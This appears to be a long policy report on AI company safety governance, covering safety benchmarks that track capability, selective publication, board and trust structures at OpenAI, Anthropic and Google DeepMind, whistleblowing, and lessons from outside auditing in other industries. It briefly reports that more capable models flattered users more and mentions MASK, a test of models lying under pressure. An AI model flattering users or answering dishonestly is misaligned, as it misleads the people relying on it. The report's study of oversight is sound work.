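Scores on about half the benchmarks rose strongly with capability, so a company could improve them by training a larger model, without doing any more safety work. Scores on some other benchmarks fell, because the more capable models in the sample flattered users more and knew more that could help an attacker.

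The choice of formula can determine which group a benchmark falls into. Suppose one model's answers always carry 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while another's always carry 95% confidence and are right 95% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the second looks more than four times better only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration measure in the table.

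When a safety score correlates highly with capability, a better score is poor evidence of any extra effort on safety. The property it measures can still be important, and a more capable model may really be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues gave one example of misuse, in which Google DeepMind presented results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's makers had included that part only for comparison and it tracked capability closely. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from very small to fairly large, so the figures may differ for today's best models.

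Later work followed the study's advice to design benchmarks whose scores don't improve with capability alone. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, the test xAI used for its limit on dishonest answers. MASK distinguishes what a model believes from what it says under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

### Choosing what outsiders see

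A company can also mislead readers by publishing only some of its results. Suppose a new model is no safer than the last one, and the company runs ten tests that each have an even chance of showing an improvement by luck. On average, five will. If the company publishes only those five, every number is true, but the model appears to have improved on every test. Publishing the list of tests before running them would prevent this, because readers could see which results were missing.

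A company may also control outside evaluations by deciding which version of a model the evaluators receive, how long they have it, which safeguards are on and which questions they may ask. It may also want to approve what they publish. Some limits are reasonable for security, but a finding of "no serious problem" after three days with one version means much less than the same finding after a month with full access. Evaluators can reduce the risk of misleading readers by stating these limits beside their conclusions, and by refusing work if the company won't let them.

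### Can a promise raise practice?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen defended promises that exceed a company's current practice. They argued that talking about ideals is a kind of action. A company that publicly describes what it wants to become gives its staff a goal to work toward and its critics a standard to judge it by, which can push it to improve. If critics treat every gap between promise and practice as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do.

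Anthropic's work on jailbreaks supports this view. The company promised more than it could do at the time, and Karnofsky credits the promise with getting several departments to work on the problem. OpenAI's promise of independent audits is a counterexample, since the company apparently never carried them out and later dropped the requirement. When the promises were published, an outsider could not easily have told which would lead to better practice.

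The difference should appear over several releases:

| Evidence | If the promise raises practice | If practice is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing hours, relative to the model's abilities | Move towards the promised level | Fall, with no better method to replace them |
| Response to a missed target | More staff, more computing power or a delay | New wording or a new exemption |
| Exceptions | Become rarer and expire | Become more common and cite earlier ones |
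| Staff who invoke the promise | Sometimes change a decision | Rarely change anything |

None of these signs is enough on its own to show that practice has drifted. Testing hours may fall because automated tests have improved, and a company may reword a target because it was badly designed. To tell whether the promise had any effect, outsiders would need figures from before and after it, and preferably from a similar company that made no such promise. They would also need a deadline, because without one a company can describe any shortfall as progress towards its ideal.

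## Can ownership, boards and staff protections change the incentives?

A deadline has little force unless someone inside the company can insist on it without losing their job. For any release, it therefore helps to know who can stop it, who can remove that person, and what each of them gains if it goes ahead. AI companies have tried several unusual arrangements to give this power to people who are more likely to put safety first. The best evidence that such an arrangement works would be a case where it changed a decision with a lot of money at stake.

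### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that took investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

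A cap that high hardly affects ordinary decisions. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If a delay cut the eventual value of the stake from $500 million to $400 million, the investor would still lose $100 million. The cap removed the investor's financial reason to oppose a delay only if the stake would exceed $1 billion either way.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority, and three of the four were outsiders with no shares in the company. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that deal might have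 collapsed without him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

Staff probably had reasons besides money for siding with Altman. Many were loyal to him, and the directors explained so little that even employees who worried about safety had no particular reason to support the board.

The crisis is also an imperfect test of a board's power over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the directors' reasons for dismissing him, they could not keep staff and investors from siding with him.

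### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, a few weeks after it dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was to lead the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Its initial task was to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

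OpenAI then proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Critics tried to block this with an open letter, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* covered. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because state attorneys general supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with both, it agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

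The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and abolished the cap, so investors now gain from every increase in the company's value. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In return for not objecting, Delaware's attorney general set several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
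- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of major changes in governance.

These powers are strong on paper, but most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at that autumn's $500 billion valuation, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion. A conscientious director could see that as less money for medical research.

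In a Ukrainian news report, Sizov (2026) wrote that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra and that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents. No public account shows the committee blocking a release or imposing a delay that management opposed. The Safety Advisory Group below it can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without waiting for their recommendation.

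The conditions may not be permanent either. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company is still for profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is developing AI responsibly.

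The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Suppose a board must choose between releasing a model now and spending $500 million on a three-month delay. It could lawfully do either, provided it considered the matter properly. (The Delaware attorney general's conditions make OpenAI's duty on safety stricter than this.)

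Directors of an ordinary company can also pay for safety if they believe it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and much safety spending can be justified this way. The special form matters most when caution would cost shareholders money even in the long run, or when a buyer offers a high price for the company and the directors think the buyer would be careless.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the interests. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's (2026) offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so a campaign group could afford to bring a case. It would probably struggle to win, because it would have to show that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, or had done so in a way no sensible person could defend. People outside the company whom a model might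 harm cannot sue under these provisions, though they may have other legal claims.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had done so in Nevada in 2024 without announcing it.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose three (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a single special share. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders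 remaining in their joint company.

Public shareholders therefore can't remove the founders' chosen directors for being too cautious or too reckless. In a letter to investors, the founders kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They gave the example of a model they had at first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities.

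The founders still have a lot to lose from a delay. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each $2 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Doing so would cut each founder's personal loss to about $400 million, but the causes they support would lose the rest.

The trustees don't have this conflict of interest, but their power is indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, possibly in the few weeks between the final tests and the launch.

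They also have to use the power they have. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), published under the pseudonym loops, notes that the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed.

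It is also unclear who can remove the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's legal designers, described a check by a supermajority of shareholders, with a threshold that rises over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust that supervises them.

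The trustees' expertise matters too. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can hire advisers, but they may have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them how serious a danger is, as NASA's senior managers relied on the shuttle's engineers.

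KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. That status exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, both of whom the trust appointed.

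### A laboratory inside Google

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company, and has no trust or charity above it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can delay a model, but Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule or replace him. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence after Google bought it in 2014, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

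Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could afford a long pause more easily than a company that sells little besides AI models and has to keep raising money. But rival chatbots threaten Google's search business, so a pause could cost Alphabet search revenue as well as sales of one model. Alphabet's structure leaves the decision to a few executives and two founders, with no one whose main duty is to object.

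| Who | Can they stop a release? | Who can remove them? | Who gains if it goes ahead? | Release they are publicly known to have stopped against management's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | OpenAI's leadership | Members who own shares | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | The Foundation's board | The Foundation, through its stake | None |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | The trust and the founders | The founders and other shareholders | None |
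| Anthropic's trustees | Only through the directors | Other trustees, and perhaps a supermajority of shareholders | Not the trustees | None |
| Head of Google DeepMind | Yes, unless Pichai overrules him | Pichai | Alphabet's shareholders | Not applicable |

The last column may understate the boards' influence. If a committee privately told management to wait, the public might never know, and managers may never propose a release that they expect the board to reject. But the costly decisions that outsiders know about so far, such as OpenAI's pause over Astra and Anthropic's delay that autumn, appear to have come from management. These structures may have helped by protecting cautious executives from impatient investors. It is unknown whether they could restrain an incautious executive, and the one board that tried to remove its chief executive failed.

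### Shares and silence

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so staff lose money along with investors when a delay lowers the company's value. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if the price fell by 10%. Shares can also make employees cautious, since a serious accident might make the shares worthless. But an employee who resigns in protest usually gives up any shares not yet earned, so objecting is more expensive for the people with the most inside knowledge.

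In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic concealed these clauses and retreated only after the criticism of OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2024 that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The post calls his claim that the wording was unclear a lie, citing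 former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to drop such agreements, accept anonymous reports and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern in the technology industry. A company funds a safety team but gradually loses interest, some of the staff speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job.

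### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at AI companies. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each report to the person who made it.

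The protection has gaps. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify, and the list of people to whom staff may report excludes journalists and private evaluators such as METR. An employee could also win a retaliation case years later, too late to delay a release.

Listing on a stock exchange gives Anthropic's staff some further protection. American law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If it fined a company $100 million for misleading investors about a safety problem, the employee who reported it could receive $10 million or more, enough to outweigh most people's losses on their shares. But these rules help only if the company deceived investors,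 so they don't cover a company that takes a terrible risk openly.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the details.

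The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups to dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

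Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said the company fired him partly for sharing a safety document with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. To judge the 2026 case, outsiders would need to see the policy and know how OpenAI treated people who shared comparable information for commercial reasons.

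The dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and it is easiest to say less. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators, without revealing anything about the individuals.

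### Leaving or staying

Others left by choice that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Unusually, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

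Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon's resignation and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In an open letter in Transformer (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that motivated reasoning had led him to minimise colleagues' warnings for years, because he loved his work and could not face the idea that it might do harm. Staff who stay to improve a company from within risk the same bias, since their salary, shares and friendships give them reasons to believe that staying does some good.

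Paul Christiano helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and returned in September 2026 to join the non-profit's board and its safety committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company rose to the occasion. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify, so his presence on the board should not count as evidence that the company is safe.

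In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so fewer people remain to complain. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release and all 50 resign, none of the remaining 950 would object. But managers have little reason to listen to people who will never leave.

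Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on the job. Christiano sits on a committee that can halt a release, and someone less worried might take his place if he left. A researcher who makes models more capable but has no say over their release mainly speeds up development, so Bengio's argument applies more strongly to them. People who stay could guard against motivated reasoning by writing down in advance what would make them resign and showing it to a friend outside the company.

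There is little evidence that individual resignations change costly decisions. Anthropic delayed training its next model within three months of Coxon's departure, but it cited security and alignment as its reasons and was under many other pressures. A collective threat is much more powerful. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and in less than a week they got the board to bring back the chief executive it had fired. No comparable share of a leading AI company's staff has yet made the same threat to stop a release.

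## What makes an outside auditor report the truth?

An outside auditor has no manager at the company it inspects and no shares in it, so it can report a problem at less risk than an employee. But in most industries the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The size of this effect is clearest in industries where someone has checked the auditors' reports, or the companies' conduct, against independent measurements.

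### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler chimneys, and sent the readings to the regulator.

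The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common type) cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

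The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
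- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeat measurements were called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

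The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported compliance less often at the reformed plants, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

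The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall reduction was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

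The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was at up to one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports seem to have changed plants' conduct only where they could lead to an expensive penalty.

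### Four reforms at once

Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the changes separately, since testing every combination would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each. They also expected some of the changes to fail on their own.

An invented example shows why random assignment and backchecks work better together. Suppose a reputation for leniency earns an auditor 60,000 rupees in future business, and losing its certificate would cost it 200,000. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, lying costs 40,000 on average, so backchecks alone would not stop it. Random assignment alone would remove the future business, but a plant could still buy a false report for a small bribe. With both reforms, the bribe would have to exceed 40,000 rupees, almost as much as the audit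 fee. If the fee is too low to cover the cost of taking readings, an auditor may invent them even without a bribe.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That comparison was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

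A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the reform would therefore have little reason to expect the same result. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the full package cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors and the people checking them might have learned to collude.

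### Certification in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

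King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

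Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large improvement even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

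Members may have looked dirtier in the study than they were because they reported their emissions more fully. Emissions also don't reflect other matters the codes covered, such as emergency planning. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

The association replied to the criticism by announcing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

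However, two later studies found no measurable benefit from the certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small benefit, but this is less likely for emissions, which are easier to measure.

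The most likely explanation is that the certifiers examined a company's management system but did not measure its pollution. A company can follow excellent procedures and still pollute as much as before, which is one of the forms of decoupling described earlier. In Gujarat, the auditors measured the pollution itself, and someone else measured it again.

### Credit ratings and Volkswagen

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid. According to the US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove that the fees distorted the grades, since almost everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall.

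Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented team that had issued them.

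In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, so that a fee would depend less on the grade. But an issuer could still choose a more lenient agency next time. Ratings were public, and investors stood to lose a lot of money if they were wrong, but publication did not solve the problem because few investors could tell a careless rating from a careful one until the losses arrived.

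Because the official laboratory test was flawed, an honest tester could have followed it exactly and still got the wrong result for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company had installed software that detected the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test without warning would have produced the same false result.

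Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy in 2014 because they put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for a non-profit group, so Volkswagen had no say in how they tested. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, only after regulators had threatened not to approve its diesel models for the next year.

### Inspections by nuclear rivals

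American nuclear utilities responded to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a government inquiry that reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more analysing data and writing the report. Besides checking equipment, they watched operators respond to simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

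Utilities pay for INPO and their executives fill most of its board, which seems to break the rule that the people being inspected should not control the inspector. But each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns, and none can choose its own inspectors or switch to a more lenient rival. The other utilities also want to know the truth, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. In the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO said that the industry oversees it but gives it enough authority to press individual members to change.

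INPO grades plants from 1 (best) to 5, and every year its president reads out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. The industry's mutual insurance company can also see the grades and charges lower premiums to the best plants. A utility could leave INPO, but it would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and it might lose its insurance.

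The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant, backs up this system. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigators, found no evidence that the agency was relying on INPO's inspections in place of its own. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plants, who read INPO's reports but could not base regulatory action on them.

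The case that established INPO's authority also shows how much it needed the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut, and a panel INPO convened condemned the owner's plan to reopen it. Several executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first warnings.

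American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the National Commission gave INPO part of the credit. INPO's contribution is plausible but much less certain than the Gujarat result, because every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, and regulation and equipment changed during the same decades. INPO still has an official role, and wrote the part on the industry's safety work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

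INPO's reports are confidential, which may make plant staff more candid but leaves the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had not issued a public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

Other industries have tried self-policing with weaker safeguards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while also lobbying against regulation. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". In finance, a voluntary programme let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

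### Which conditions carry over to AI

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing or too weak | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client does not choose or pay its own auditor | Gujarat's reform; nuclear power, through collective payment | Credit ratings; Gujarat's old system | Yes, but there are few auditors to choose from |
| Someone repeats a random sample of the auditor's work | Gujarat's reform | Gujarat's old system | For records, yes; for tests of ability, only partly |
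| The auditor sees normal operations | Nuclear power; the road tests of Volkswagen's cars | Volkswagen's laboratory tests | Yes, and it may matter more |
| The results reach the public or someone with power to act | Nuclear power; Gujarat's reform | Responsible Care's self-assessments | Yes, if a capable regulator reads them |
| A bad result is expensive | Nuclear power; Gujarat's dirtiest plants | Responsible Care | Only if the law or customers make it so |

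Separating the auditor's income from the client's approval carries over to AI most directly, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on how to measure danger. Random assignment is harder to carry over if there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can properly test the most capable AI models, a company will get its favourite a third of the time, and each auditor will keep auditing the same few companies. A regulator would also hesitate to ban a dishonest auditor if that removed a third of the country's testing capacity.

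INPO dealt with a shortage of experts by borrowing them from utilities and paying its own staff industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, for about 400 employees. With enough funding, AI auditors could also match industry salaries, but borrowing engineers from rival companies would be much harder. King and Lenox noted that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities, whereas an AI engineer who inspected a rival could learn methods very valuable to his own employer.

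Backchecks work for pollution because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But two teams that try to make an AI model help with a cyberattack may get very different results because one thought of a better approach. If auditors lost money whenever a second team disagreed with them, they would have a reason to run only standard tests, and a team that found a new danger might be penalized for it.

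Accuracy pay is therefore better suited to questions with definite answers, such as whether a company's monitoring software was running, which version of a model the testers received, or how many people could copy its weights. Auditors' skill has to be checked differently. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Similarly, a regulator could plant a flaw in a model and count how many auditors find it. This would show whether auditors can find known kinds of flaw, but not whether they would recognise a new one.

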